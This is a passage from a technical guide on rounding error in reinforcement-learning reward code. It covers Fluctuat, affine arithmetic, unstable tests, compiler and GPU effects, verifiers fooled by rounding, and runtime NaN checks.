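Fluctuat also splits the error e by program location. When a line computes z = x + y, the errors in x and y carry over to z under their original labels, and the line adds its own error from rounding the sum. For a product, (r_x + e_x)(r_y + e_y) differs from r_x r_y by r_x e_y + r_y e_x + e_x e_y, and the line again adds its own rounding error. Multiplying a variable by 60 therefore makes its earlier errors 60 times larger, but they keep the labels of the lines where they began. Fluctuat shows the result as a bar graph, with line numbers along the bottom and a bar for the size of each line's contribution.

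The user states the input ranges in the source code. The user can also give an input an initial error, for example from an inaccurate sensor, and limit how much the input changes between loop iterations.

If a calculation may overflow or has no defined result, the analysis reports only that the value could be anything, so it is best to remove such faults with Astrée first. In *Towards an industrial use of FLUCTUAT on safety-critical avionics software*, Delmas, Goubault and colleagues propose a similar division of work, in which Astrée computes ranges over the complete program and Fluctuat analyses individual routines within those ranges.

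### Affine forms

Fluctuat has its own remedy for the false alarms that intervals cause when variables are related. For x in [2, 5], for example, intervals give [−3, 3] for x − x. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003), in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*, use this example to explain affine forms, which write each quantity as

x = x₀ + x₁ε₁ + x₂ε₂ + … + xₙεₙ

Here x₀ is the middle of the range. Each symbol ε stands for an unknown number between −1 and 1, and its coefficient is the most that this unknown can move x. For x in [2, 5] the form is 3.5 + 1.5ε₁, and subtracting it from itself gives exactly 0. Variables that share a symbol are correlated, and their coefficients determine how. To turn a form back into a range, the analyzer adds the sizes of the coefficients and goes that far on either side of x₀.

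Adding affine forms or multiplying them by constants gives another affine form, but multiplying two of them produces squares and cross terms. The analyzer replaces these with a new symbol whose coefficient is large enough to cover their range. For x in [3, 5], x is 4 + ε₁ and 10 − x is 6 − ε₁, so their product is 24 + 2ε₁ − ε₁². The simplest rule bounds the last term by ±1 and gives 24 + 2ε₁ + ε₂, which is between 21 and 27.

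| Expression | Range of x | Intervals | Affine forms | True range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x − x | [2, 5] | [−3, 3] | 0 | 0 |
| x − 0.75x | [0, 2] | [−1.5, 2] | [0, 0.5] | [0, 0.5] |
| x(10 − x) | [3, 5] | [15, 35] | [21, 27] | [21, 25] |

Affine forms can also tighten the error bound and trace the error to the right line. In the second example, Goubault and Putot store 0.75x in a variable y on one line and compute x − y on the next, both in binary64. With intervals, both lines appear to add rounding error, for a total of about 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁶. With affine forms, only the first line adds error, and the total is 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶. The affine forms show that y is always about three quarters of x, so Sterbenz's theorem applies. It states that if two floating-point numbers are within a factor of 2 of each other, their difference is also a floating-point number, so the subtraction needs no rounding.

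*Perturbed affine arithmetic for invariant computation in numerical program analysis* (2008) argues that affine forms are much more precise on non-linear calculations than octagons, one of the methods Astrée uses to relate variables. Affine forms can still overestimate badly when a formula multiplies a variable by itself several times. In that case, Fluctuat can divide an input range into pieces and analyse each one separately.

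Goubault and Putot bounded the difference between (x − 1)⁴ and its expanded polynomial, which are equal in exact arithmetic. For x between 0 and 1, intervals gave bounds of [−8, 8], and affine forms gave about [−1.95, 1.94]. With 1,000 subdivisions, the bounds narrowed to ±0.000002 after 78 seconds. The same method can check that a stable rewrite of a reward term still computes the original function.

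### A progress reward worked by hand

A robot that has to reach a distant target often gets a reward for progress, such as (previous distance − distance) × 60. With 60 decisions per second, this is the robot's speed toward the target in metres per second. Suppose the distances are between 512 and 1,000 metres and the program stores them in binary32.

1. In this range the ulp is 2⁻¹⁴ metres, or about 0.06 millimetres. Rounding changes each stored distance by at most half of that, 2⁻¹⁵ metres.
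2. Any two distances in the range are within a factor of 2 of each other, so the subtraction is exact. The difference is off by at most 2⁻¹⁴ metres, which comes entirely from the two stored distances.
3. Multiplying by 60 increases this to 60 × 2⁻¹⁴, or about 0.0037 metres per second.

The reward is off by at most 0.4 percent at a true speed of 1 metre per second, and by at most 37 percent at 0.01 metres per second. The reward can only take values about 0.0037 apart, so at a steady speed of 0.01 metres per second it switches between about 0.0073 and 0.0110.

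The next table shows how Fluctuat's rules divide the bound among the lines, assuming the user limits the change in distance to 1 metre per step.

| Line | Largest contribution to the reward's error |
|---|---|
| Store the previous distance | 0.0018 |
| Store the current distance | 0.0018 |
| Subtract | 0 |
| Multiply by 60 | 0.000002 |

The multiplication is exact for such small changes, but the general rule allows for a rounding error of half an ulp of the result. Without the 1-metre limit, the analyzer would have to allow for a change of 488 metres and a reward of 29,280, and the last entry would be about 0.001.

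The program had already lost the digits when it stored the distances, much as the one-pass variance formula loses them in the squares. Computing the subtraction in binary64, as someone who knows about catastrophic cancellation might try, would therefore change nothing.

Storing the distances in binary64 reduces the maximum error to about 7 × 10⁻¹². A program that uses binary32 can instead store positions relative to a nearby origin. For a robot on a straight track, progress is the change in its position. If the position is always within 8 metres of the origin, the reward is off by at most about 60 × 2⁻²¹, or 0.00003, which is 0.3 percent of 0.01 metres per second. The program has to subtract the origin before it rounds to binary32, because rounding a position at 800 metres loses digits that subtracting the origin afterwards can't restore. When the origin moves, the program must convert the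 previous position to the new origin. Otherwise the jump in position counts as progress, as it can after a MuJoCo reset.

In two or three dimensions, let s be the robot's latest step, and let v and w be the vectors from the robot to the target before and after it. Since v − w = s, the progress ‖v‖ − ‖w‖ equals s·(v + w)/(‖v‖ + ‖w‖). This form uses the small step directly, so rounding in the long vectors hardly matters. The denominator approaches zero as the robot nears the target, so at short distances the code should subtract the distances instead, which is accurate there.

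As with HalfCheetah's positions, only the first and last stored distances affect the total, so the error usually can't build up over an episode. The total is also off by at most 0.0037.

Clipping negative rewards to 0 removes this protection. At 800 metres, a robot that trembles across a rounding boundary, with a true movement of less than a micrometre, would then earn 0.0037 on every second step, which is negligible. At 1,000,000 metres, the ulp is 0.0625 and the same trembling would earn 3.75 on every second step. This averages about 1.9 per step, more than the robot would earn by walking toward the target at 1 metre per second.

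### Unstable tests

An `if` statement can turn a tiny rounding error into a large error. A test is unstable if, for the same input, rounding can make the program take a different branch than exact arithmetic would. Suppose a robot gets a bonus of 10 when its distance d to the target is at most 0.1 metres. If d is stored in binary32, a distance of exactly 0.1 metres is rounded to about 0.1000000015. A plain 0.1 in C is a binary64 constant, which is much closer to 0.1, so the test `d <= 0.1` is false. The robot misses the whole bonus because of a rounding error of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ metres.

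*Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations* (Goubault and Putot, 2013) explains that Fluctuat originally assumed that the real-number and floating-point computations take the same branch at each test. When they could take different branches, Fluctuat warned of an unstable test, but its error bounds could be too small. The paper's newer method finds the inputs for which the branches can differ and adds a separate error term for the difference between the branches' results.

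In one example, x is between 1 and 3, and the program's copy of it has a small positive error u. The code sets y to x + 2 if x ≤ 2, and to x otherwise.

1. Write the exact value of x as 2 + ε, with ε between −1 and 1. Exact arithmetic takes the first branch if ε ≤ 0.
2. The program's value is 2 + ε + u, so the program takes the second branch if ε > −u.
3. Both conditions hold when −u < ε ≤ 0. The first branch gives 4 + ε and the second gives 2 + ε, so the jump is −2.
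4. The opposite mismatch would require ε > 0 and ε ≤ −u, which is impossible.

Fluctuat labels the jump with the test that caused it and reports it separately from ordinary rounding. One square-root routine, adapted from industrial code, uses different formulas below and above 2. At 2 the formulas give about 1.4375 and 1.4142, so the result can be off by 0.023. The older analysis left out this jump and gave a maximum error of about 0.0005. The newer analysis gives a bound of 0.039.

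An unstable test rarely matters if the robot can earn the bonus only once, because a robot that misses by a billionth of a metre can move slightly closer. The risk is greater if the code gives the bonus each time the robot enters the target zone. Rounding alone could then switch the test's result back and forth for a robot at the boundary. If the test registered an entry on every second step, a bonus of 10 would add up to 5,000 over 1,000 steps.

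Giving the bonus once per episode prevents this. The bonus could also rise gradually, from 0 at 0.11 metres to 10 at 0.1, so that an error of 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ metres changes it by 0.0000015. Goubault and Putot tested a similar design, an interpolator whose pieces join without a jump. An input error of 0.00001 caused an output error of at most about 0.000036, even though the tests between the pieces were unstable.

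Loop conditions can be unstable too. One of their examples computes a square root by repeated approximation and stops when two successive results differ by less than a set tolerance. For inputs from 16 to 16.002, it always stops after six rounds in exact arithmetic. In binary32 it never stops for some inputs, because rounding keeps successive results further apart than the tolerance. A physics solver with too small a tolerance has the same weakness. If it also has an iteration limit, it will stop there, possibly with a less accurate answer than its settings suggest.

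### Results on industrial code

Most of the published applications concern control software. In *Static Analysis of the Accuracy in Control Systems*, Goubault, Putot and colleagues analysed code for aircraft engines and a filter from the protection system of nuclear reactors. Delmas and colleagues, at Airbus and CEA-LIST, used routines similar to those in Airbus's software library because they couldn't publish the real code.

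| Program | Size | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Military engine controller | 2,358 lines | Fuel command within 0.001, for one test sequence |
| Reactor protection filter, in binary32 | One filter | Output within 0.00019 |
| Arctangent | Four short functions | Within 4.83 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Sine from a table | Four short functions | Within 4.97 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| Part of a navigation program | About 10,000 lines | Analysis took 33 seconds, no error bound given |
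| Spacecraft function | 33,000 lines | No error bound given |

The engine bound covers only the single path that Fluctuat followed through the controller for 2,500 consecutive inputs, so it does not extend to other flights. The bounds that cover whole ranges of inputs come from short routines and a simplified version of the filter. Most reward functions are closer in size to these than to a complete controller.

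Even a short routine can be hard to analyse. For a square-root routine with inputs from 0.1 to 20, Fluctuat needed 100,000 subdivisions to prove that the error stayed below 2.56 × 10⁻¹³ and that the routine took at most six iterations. The routine's designers had intended it for inputs from 10⁻⁵⁰ to 10⁵⁰. Running Fluctuat on that range showed that the routine could need up to 95 iterations, too many for the engine's timing limits. Goubault and colleagues report that a different algorithm has since replaced it.

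The rounding bound covers only the difference between the program's result and the same formula's result in exact arithmetic, so a small bound doesn't show that the formula is right. The arctangent routine uses the approximation x(1 − x²/(3 + 1.8x²)) between 0 and 1. At x = 1 this gives about 0.7917, while the true arctangent is about 0.7854. The difference of 0.006 is more than ten trillion times the rounding bound. In the same way, Fluctuat could show that a program accurately computes a badly designed reward. A reviewer should therefore look at the range of values as well as the error.

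The sine routine had a real fault in how it reduces large angles to between −180 and 180 degrees. It subtracts 360 times the whole part of (x + 180)/360. For an angle just below 540 degrees, the quotient is just below 2, so the routine should subtract 360. But rounding can make the quotient exactly 2, and the routine then subtracts 720 and gets an angle just below −180, which makes the table lookup that follows read past the end of the array. Fluctuat reported an unstable test and the invalid access, and Delmas and colleagues added an entry to the table. Reward code that wraps angles this way needs the same check.

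After the repair, the first detailed analysis took four hours and gave an error bound of 0.0175, far too large for a table accurate to 0.0001. Delmas and colleagues ran sample inputs and found errors of only about 10⁻¹⁶, which suggested the analysis was imprecise. They then analysed each table point and each gap between points separately. This took 97 seconds and gave the bound of 4.97 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Fluctuat attributed more than 99 percent of that bound to the line `dx=2*x`. But doubling a binary floating-point number is exact unless it overflows, so the line can't cause rounding error. The analyzer appears to have applied its general allowance for multiplication. The error graph shows where the bound comes from, so a reviewer should check that a line loses accuracy before rewriting it.

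### Other tools and recent work

Four other tools prove bounds on rounding error. They can produce proofs that a separate checker verifies, so the user doesn't have to trust the tools themselves.

| Tool | What it accepts | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| FPTaylor | Formulas with input ranges, without loops or branches | A maximum rounding error over the ranges |
| Daisy | Real-number functions in a subset of Scala, with input ranges | A maximum error for a chosen number format; it can also select formats to meet an error target |
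| PRECiSA | Functional programs with branches and limited loops | A maximum error, including jumps from unstable tests |
| Gappa | Formulas with explicit rounding and a property to prove | That the stated range or error bound holds, sometimes with hints from the user |

Any of them could handle the progress reward, which is a short formula without loops. Fluctuat is more useful when the reward is part of existing C code with loops, or when the reviewer doesn't know which line to repair. For rewards with thresholds, PRECiSA is a better choice than FPTaylor. *Automatic generation and verification of test-stable floating-point code* (2020) describes another way to handle thresholds, by generating programs that stop with a warning when rounding might change which branch they take.

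*Mechanizing Olver's Error Arithmetic* (2025) gives machine-checked proofs for relative precision, an alternative to relative error. The computed value is written as the exact value times e^δ, and the size of δ is bounded. When a program multiplies two such values, their δs add, whereas ordinary relative errors a and b combine to a + b + ab. The paper demonstrates the method on an inner product, the sum of products in many reward formulas. This work is a basis for future tools and doesn't analyse existing programs. *Accurate Residues for Floating-Point Debugging* (2026) is about debugging, where tools often compare actual runs with more precise shadow values.

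*Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (2026) is among the works that bound the probability of a large rounding error instead of the worst-case error. Probabilistic bounds can be much smaller than worst-case bounds, because rounding errors in a long calculation rarely all have the same sign. They are less suitable for reward code because the probabilities depend on how often each input occurs, which training changes.

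## Preparing Python and GPU code for a sound analyzer

Astrée and Fluctuat analyze C code, but programmers write most reward functions in Python, using NumPy, PyTorch or JAX, and often run them on a GPU. Someone therefore has to produce a C version of the function first. The result applies to training only if the C version computes the same reward, every input stays in its stated range, and the training machine's arithmetic matches the analyzer's model of it.

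### Translating the reward into C

The translation is easiest when the reward is a separate function that takes a few numbers and returns one. Suppose a gripper with two motors has to reach an object, and the reward depends on the gap g and the effort of the motors:

```python
def reward(dx, dy, a):
    g = np.sqrt(dx**2 + dy**2)
    return 1 / (g + 0.01) - 0.1 * np.sum(a**2)
```

The C version has no arrays, loops or memory allocation, so it suits almost any analyzer:

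```c
float reward(float dx, float dy, float a0, float a1) {
    float g = sqrtf(dx*dx + dy*dy);
    float effort = a0*a0 + a1*a1;
    return 1.0f / (g + 0.01f) - 0.1f * effort;
}
```

Training code often computes the reward for thousands of simulations at once. The C version needs to compute it for only one, unless the formula combines values from different simulations, for example by subtracting the batch average.

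Someone translating Python code into C by hand may write what the code was meant to do instead of what it does. For example, subtracting a NumPy array of shape (4096, 1) from one of shape (4096,) produces a 4096 × 4096 array of differences, and a C version written for single numbers would hide this mistake. Code that wraps angles can also change behavior, because −190 % 360 is 170 in Python, but fmod(−190, 360) is −190 in C. The number format can differ too, since NumPy uses binary64 by default while PyTorch and JAX use binary32.

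A tracer avoids some of these errors by running the Python function and recording each operation. JAX's `make_jaxpr`, for example, produces a list of elementary operations that a script can turn into C line by line. But some tracers, including PyTorch's older `torch.jit.trace`, record only the branch that runs on the example input. If the example is outside the zone where the robot earns a bonus, the recorded code omits the bonus, so the proof doesn't cover it.

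Array code often uses `where` instead of `if`, which computes both alternatives and then selects one. In `where(d > 0, 1/d, 0)`, the program still divides by zero when d is 0 and then discards the infinity, so an analyzer will report the division. Using `where` to choose a non-zero divisor before dividing removes that alarm, though a tiny d still produces a very large result.

With either method, the reviewer should run both versions on many random inputs and on the edges of every range. Differences of a few ulps are normal, but larger ones probably mean the translation is wrong.

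Library functions need stubs, and a stub's bounds on results shouldn't be tighter than the library guarantees. IEEE 754 specifies the result of a square root exactly, but libraries differ on functions such as sine. In *The pitfalls of verifying floating-point computations*, David Monniaux reports that one system returned about 1.671 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the sine of 14,885,392,687 and another returned about 1.480 × 10⁻¹⁰, though he chose the input to make the difference large. A cautious stub for exp(x) with x ≤ 0 would allow results up to 1.00001, so that an analyzer warns that √(1 − exp(x)) could take the square root of a negative number.

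Frama-C and Mopsa can also analyze the C version. Frama-C is open source, and its Eva plug-in computes ranges in a similar way to Astrée and by default warns about operations that can produce infinity or NaN. Mopsa, a research analyzer, also reads Python, but NumPy and PyTorch do their arithmetic in compiled code outside the Python source, so a Python analyzer needs a model of each function the reward calls. Translating a short formula to C is probably less work.

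### Where input ranges come from

Every input range we give the analyzer needs a reason why the input can't leave it. Limits on motor commands are reliable if the environment clips each command before using it. Joint limits are less reliable, because many simulators enforce them with a stiff spring that the robot can push past. The ranges an environment declares for its observations often don't help because they are infinite. Logs from earlier runs show only the states the robot reached under earlier policies, and an optimizer may take it to others.

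Stating very wide ranges makes the analyzer raise alarms about states the robot can't reach. The table shows the results of binary32 interval analysis for two formulas that depend on the robot's speed v.

| Stated range of v, in m/s | 1/(5 − 0.2v) | e^v/(1 + e^v) |
|---|---|---|
| −20 to 20 | No alarm, divisor in [1, 9] | No alarm |
| −50 to 50 | Possible division by zero | No alarm |
| −100 to 100 | Possible division by zero | Possible overflow |
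| Not stated | Possible division by zero | Possible overflow |

If the robot can't exceed 20 metres per second, every alarm in the table is false. A reviewer who has to dismiss dozens of false alarms may also dismiss a real one. The reaching reward is less sensitive, because its divisor is at least 0.01 for any gap. Even with offsets of up to 1,000 metres, the analyzer should raise only the alarms that the squares can cause.

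The most dependable range is one that the program enforces. The designer chooses limits that cover all sensible behaviour, and the code checks them immediately before it calls the reward function:

```python
ok = (abs(dx) <= 2) & (abs(dy) <= 2) & np.all(abs(a) <= 1)
```

If `ok` is false, the code treats the step as failed and doesn't use the reward. NaN also makes `ok` false. With these limits the reward is between about 0.15 and 100, and the proof covers every step that passes.

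The range check should be ordinary code, because Python removes `assert` statements when someone runs it with the `-O` option. The check also has to use the same values as the reward. If the program checks binary64 values and then converts them to binary32, a value just under a limit can round to just above it. This can't happen if binary32 can represent the limit exactly, as it can 2 but not 0.1. A range that is too narrow rejects good behaviour, so the program should count rejections.

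In Frama-C, a line such as `requires -2 <= dx <= 2;` above the C function gives the Eva plug-in the range of `dx`, and the E-ACSL plug-in can turn the same line into a runtime check.

### Why whole simulators are harder

An analyzer that could also handle the simulator would not need stated ranges, because it would compute them from the starting position and the motor limits. In practice, the computed ranges tend to grow until they are too wide to be useful.

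The spring from the section on simulators shows why. With semi-implicit Euler and ωh = 1, a mass that starts at rest 1 metre from the centre never moves more than 1 metre away. Let u be the distance it moves in one step. Each step replaces u with u − x and then x with x + u. Intervals don't record that the spring pulls the mass back, so the analysis has to assume that the terms add up:

| Step | Largest true distance so far | Interval bound on distance |
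|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 13 |
| 4 | 1 | 34 |

The bound grows about 2.6-fold per step and exceeds the largest binary32 number after 93 steps. Astrée's domain for digital filters is designed for linear loops of this kind, but a robot's motion isn't linear, and its equations change whenever a contact starts or ends.

Contact solvers are also hard to analyze because they repeat a calculation until the forces stop changing, and the number of repetitions depends on the data. They also divide by quantities that are positive for mathematical reasons that intervals don't capture, so each such division can raise a false alarm. A long simulated episode can easily involve millions of operations, and Jia and Rinard (2020) say in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that nobody had applied the general methods of floating-point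 analysis to neural-network problems of that size.

A single step is much easier to analyse. The reviewer replaces the contact solver with a stub that returns any acceleration up to, say, 10,000 metres per second squared, and analyses only the code that updates the state and computes the reward. If the speed is at most 20 metres per second before a step of 0.01 seconds, it is at most 120 afterwards, so nothing overflows. A speed of 120 is outside the permitted range, but the check that runs before the reward is computed rejects it.

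The program checks at every step that the simulation is in range, so the proof only has to cover steps where the check passes. If the reward never exceeds 100 on those steps, an episode of 1,000 steps can't return more than 100,000. The program also has to check the solver's output against the 10,000 limit, because otherwise the limit in the stub is an unverified assumption.

### When the running code differs from the source

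A proof about C source code can fail for the running program because the compiler or the hardware does different arithmetic from what the proof assumes. Monniaux describes a routine, adapted from a real safety-critical system, that wraps an angle to between −180 and 180 degrees. The analyzer Astrée could not prove that the result was at least −180. Monniaux tried to prove it himself, failed, and then looked for a counterexample.

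He found that the largest binary64 number below 180 triggers the fault. As in the sine routine that Fluctuat analysed, rounding makes the routine subtract one turn too many. The result is slightly less than −180, so a table lookup can read the memory before the table. In his example, that memory contained 10³⁰⁸, and the interpolated output was about 2.8 × 10²⁹⁴. Testers had missed the fault because optimised builds for older Intel processors kept extra digits that hid it, and because they had tested values close to 180 but not the number immediately below it.

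In binary32, the same fault occurs at 180 − 2⁻¹⁶, a value that a uniformly random angle equals about once in 24 million tries. Across 4,096 parallel simulations, the fault occurs about once every 5,800 steps.

#### Fused multiply-add

Many processors can compute a × b + c in one operation, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. This is usually more accurate, but it can invalidate a proof that relies on two equal products cancelling. Suppose the code for a drone that has to hover above a target computes its horizontal distance as √(r² − h²), where r is the total distance and h the height. If the code checks that r ≥ h ≥ 0 and rounds both squares before subtracting, the rounded r² can't be smaller than the rounded h², so the code never takes the square root of a negative number.

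A fused operation may subtract the rounded h² from the exact r². When r and h are both 1.00030517578125, rounding to binary32 increases the square by about 2.6 × 10⁻⁸. The difference is about −2.6 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 0, and its square root is NaN. This happens when the drone is directly above the target, where the reward should be highest.

The C standard lets compilers fuse operations and defines a directive to prevent it, but in 2007 gcc ignored that directive, according to Monniaux. NVIDIA's CUDA compiler fuses operations by default unless `-fmad=false` is set. A reviewer can check whether a particular build fuses operations by running the drone formula with the numbers above.

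Interval bounds usually remain valid when the compiler fuses a multiplication and an addition. According to Monniaux, Astrée rounds the bounds outward, which keeps the result inside the interval whether the processor rounds once, twice or with extra digits. A proof that depends on exact equality can fail, because fusion can change the rounded result.

#### Fast-math options

Compilers have options, often called fast-math, that let them treat floating-point numbers more like real numbers. Some of these options let the compiler assume that NaN and infinity never occur. Monniaux compiled four expressions for the minimum of x and y that differ only in how they handle NaN and the sign of zero. With fast-math, gcc compiled all four as the first, `x < y ? x : y`. If x is NaN and y is 1, two of the expressions should return NaN, but the compiled code returns 1.

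A compiler that assumes there are no NaNs can also remove the run-time check on which the proof depends. It can delete a test for NaN, or replace "not (x ≤ 2)" with "x > 2", which is false when x is NaN. The reviewer should therefore pass NaN to the final compiled program and confirm that it rejects the step.

#### Precision and very small numbers

A guard against division by zero can fail if the program changes precision after the check. The number 10⁻⁸ passes a nonzero check in binary32, but becomes zero when mixed-precision code converts it to binary16 before dividing. Some processors also have a mode that replaces very small results with zero to save time. `x - y` can then be zero even when `x` and `y` differ, so `if (x != y) r = 1/(x - y);` can still divide by zero. A minimum divisor of 0.01 avoids both problems.

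#### Sums on a GPU

A GPU usually adds a long list of numbers in parallel groups, so it adds them in a different order from the C loop. Slides from Continental (2026), a car-parts company working on neural-network verification, show how this can produce a result outside the interval computed by even careful interval arithmetic. In binary64, adding 1 and 1 first and then 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ + 2, and the interval for that order contains only this number. Adding each 1 separately to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³, which is outside the interval.

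A standard bound on the rounding error of a sum, whatever the order of addition, is about (n − 1) × u × S, where n is the number of terms, u is half the gap between 1 and the next larger floating-point number, and S is the sum of the terms' absolute values. For 1,000 binary32 terms with absolute values no larger than 1, the bound is at most about 0.06. A reviewer can widen the range of the sum by that amount in the C version.

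### Verifiers fooled by rounding

Many neural-network verifiers treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although both the network and the verifier round their results, so their proofs can be wrong.

Jia and Rinard tested MIPVerify, a verifier that is supposed to always either prove that no small change to an image can alter a network's classification or find a change that does. They darkened each image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no permitted change would alter the classification. They then took the permitted variant closest to being misclassified and randomly adjusted its pixels by up to about 2 × 10⁻⁷, looking for a version that the network misclassified.

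Jia and Rinard tested 32 images from each of two datasets with five ways of running the network in PyTorch, and found a counterexample to the supposed proof in 82 of the 320 cases. The count ranged from 8 out of 64 for one GPU method to 32 out of 64 for another that is faster but rounds less accurately. They chose images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so ordinary images would fail less often.

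CROWN, a less exact verifier, did better because its looser bounds left a margin. It proved the property for 29 of the 32 original images in one dataset and for none of the darkened ones. But Jia and Rinard fooled it under all five methods when they could also choose the network's weights.

The discrepancy can be large. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a network that adds a huge number, its negative and 1. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1. If the verifier's solver adds it earlier, the 1 is lost to rounding and the result is 0, so the analysis omits a whole region of the network's behaviour. They tested 500 values of one parameter with 17 sizes of the huge number, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. The verifier MIPVerify gave the wrong answer every time, with each of three solvers.

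Such a network is easy to spot because of its enormous weights, so Zombori and colleagues spread them over 20 or 50 layers. Spreading 2⁵⁴ this way gives a typical weight of about 6.5 with 20 layers or 2.1 with 50. These networks still fooled all three solvers in 92 to 99 percent of trials at 2⁵⁴, and in every trial at larger values. Similarly, a reviewer who checks reward code only for large constants can miss a product of many moderate factors that later cancels.

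Some verifiers account for rounding, but not necessarily the rounding of the deployed program. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes several verifiers that correctly bound the full-precision value. The deployed program's result can still fall outside such a bound, as in the sum with 2⁵³.

Jia and Rinard suggest restricting a network to multiples of fixed steps, so that rounding to the nearest multiple removes any small error. Reward code can similarly store each term as a whole number of thousandths. Binary32 represents every whole number up to 16,777,216 exactly, so if the absolute values of the terms add up to less than that, their sum is the same in any order.

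### Static tools for neural networks

Some rewards come from a neural network, such as a model that scores text, and translating the network into straight-line C is impractical. Two research tools instead analyze its computation graph, which lists the network's operations and how they connect, to find operations that can produce NaN or infinity.

*Detecting Numerical Bugs in Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2020) presents DEBAR, which analyzes TensorFlow graphs. To save time, DEBAR keeps one interval for each group of array elements that go through the same operations. It also records simple linear relations between groups, much as affine forms do. In one example, a program makes rectangles from a centre c in [−1, 1] and an offset o in [1, 2], then divides by their area. Plain intervals put the width, (c + o) − (c − o), in [0, 6], so the area's range includes zero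 and the analysis raises a false alarm. The linear relations simplify the width to 2o, which puts the area in [4, 16] and removes the alarm.

Zhang and colleagues ran DEBAR on nine architectures with known faults, and it found every fault without a false alarm. On 48 large real architectures, it gave 529 warnings, of which 299 were correct and about 43 percent were false. The analysis took 2.6 to 135.4 seconds per architecture. Keeping a separate interval for every array element is more precise, but that analysis did not finish within 30 minutes on 33 architectures.

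RANUM, a later tool, also handles PyTorch programs whose graphs change as they run. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability Assurance for Deep Neural Network Architectures Against Numerical Defects*, tested RANUM and DEBAR on 63 programs with 79 known defects. RANUM found all 79 and DEBAR found 48, and each took about 3 seconds per program. The 31 defects DEBAR missed were in PyTorch programs it couldn't handle. The comparison didn't measure false alarms.

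Li and colleagues describe RANUM's intervals as sound, but only for the input and weight ranges the user gives. They use −1 to 1 for the weights of a well-known image network, for example, because trained weights are typically that small. Nothing enforces these ranges, so a reward model needs the same kind of run-time check as a formula, applied to its inputs and, after each update, to its weights.

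RANUM also tries to confirm each warning by constructing a training example and an input that together cause the failure. It succeeded in 733 of 790 runs. It never succeeded for four defects. Two of these cause a failure only when a divisor is very close to zero, so RANUM can correctly report this kind of fault and still be unable to trigger it.

In a separate comparison with developers' repairs, Li and colleagues judged that 13 of 53 defects needed no repair, in some cases because a randomly initialised divisor would rarely come close enough to zero to cause a failure. That reasoning is unsafe for a reward because training may push the divisor toward zero. RANUM's repairs need the same caution. It can suggest keeping a logarithm's input at or above 10⁻³⁸, which prevents an infinite result. The same limit on a divisor would also prevent infinity, but it would still allow a reward of 10³⁸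 when the numerator is 1.

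## Catching numerical faults while the code runs

Astrée and Fluctuat need a C version of the reward and a range for every input. Tools that check a program while it runs avoid most of that work, and some can be switched on with a single line. They check only the calculations the program performs, so they can miss faults in states it doesn't reach. The fastest tools can stay on throughout training, while the slowest are better suited to short tests of the reward function.

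### Checks in the training loop

A limit on the reward is the cheapest check and catches the most. The designer works out the lowest and highest rewards the formula should return, and the code compares every raw reward with them:

```python
ok = (r >= r_min) & (r <= r_max)
```

If `ok` is false, the code treats the step as failed. NaN and infinity both make it false, as long as the limits are finite. A test for non-finite values alone, such as `np.isfinite(r)`, would accept a reward of 1,000,000. Either test takes a few operations per step, far fewer than the physics takes.

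A finite check can miss most corrupted values. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) examined about 600 million values corrupted by GPU hardware faults and found that only 1.01 percent were NaN or infinity. A value is NaN or infinity only if every exponent bit is 1, and most ordinary numbers are several bit changes away from that. Faults in reward formulas have other causes, but they also often produce finite results. For example, 1/d in binary32 is finite for every positive d above about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

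VecCheckNan, from Stable-Baselines3, tests actions, observations and rewards for NaN and infinity, and reports where the bad value came from. It wraps the simulation:

```python
env = VecCheckNan(env, raise_exception=True)
```

VecCheckNan only prints a warning unless `raise_exception=True` is set. It should wrap the simulator directly, because a wrapper in between that clips or cleans rewards could turn an infinity into an ordinary number before VecCheckNan checks it. VecCheckNan also doesn't check values computed inside the reward function. If that function gives a bonus of 10 for a NaN distance, VecCheckNan reports the fault only if the NaN also appears in the observation.

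A finite check reveals that a simulation has failed, but not what led to it. The NaN guard in mjlab keeps the last 100 simulation states in memory. When it finds NaN or infinity in the positions, velocities, accelerations or sensor readings, it writes those states and the robot model to disk. It's off by default, and one option turns it on:

```
uv run train <task-name> --enable-nan-guard True
```

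The command `uv run viz-nan` opens the saved file in a viewer, where the reviewer can step through the states one at a time. With a time step of 0.005 seconds, 100 states cover the last half second. The guard saves up to five of the failed simulations and stops after the first file, so capturing a later fault with a different cause requires another run.

The documentation lists positions and velocities among the saved values, but not motor commands, so anyone who wants to simulate the failing step again should log those too. The guard doesn't check the reward or detect states that are finite but absurd, such as a robot 1,000 kilometres away. mjlab says the guard adds almost no overhead when it's off, but gives no figure for when it's on.

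### Hardware traps and NumPy errors

In a C or C++ program on Linux, one call before the simulation starts makes the processor stop at the operation that fails:

```c
feenableexcept(FE_DIVBYZERO | FE_INVALID | FE_OVERFLOW);
```

The processor detects these exceptions anyway, so a trap adds almost no overhead until one occurs. A debugger then shows the exact line. The call leaves out underflow, which is often harmless, and inexact results, which are routine. Some ARM processors don't support traps, and the function returns −1 if it can't enable them.

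Most arithmetic on an existing NaN does not trigger a trap, but some comparisons do. Under IEEE 754, the usual versions of < and > raise an invalid operation when a value is NaN, so a trap can stop the program at a comparison such as `h < 0.3`. Not every compiler uses those versions, so this behavior needs to be tested in the compiled program.

A trap can also stop a correct program. Array code that uses `where` may divide by zero harmlessly, and some libraries produce infinities on purpose. Traps are therefore easier to enable in a small test program than in a complete training run.

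NumPy has its own setting:

```python
np.seterr(divide="raise", over="raise", invalid="raise")
```

The Stable-Baselines3 example uses `all="raise"`, which also stops at underflow, so a reward of exp(−d²) can stop the run just because the target is far away. By default, NumPy warns and continues, and Python normally prints a repeated warning only once for each line of code. A fault that occurs a million times may therefore leave a single message in the log.

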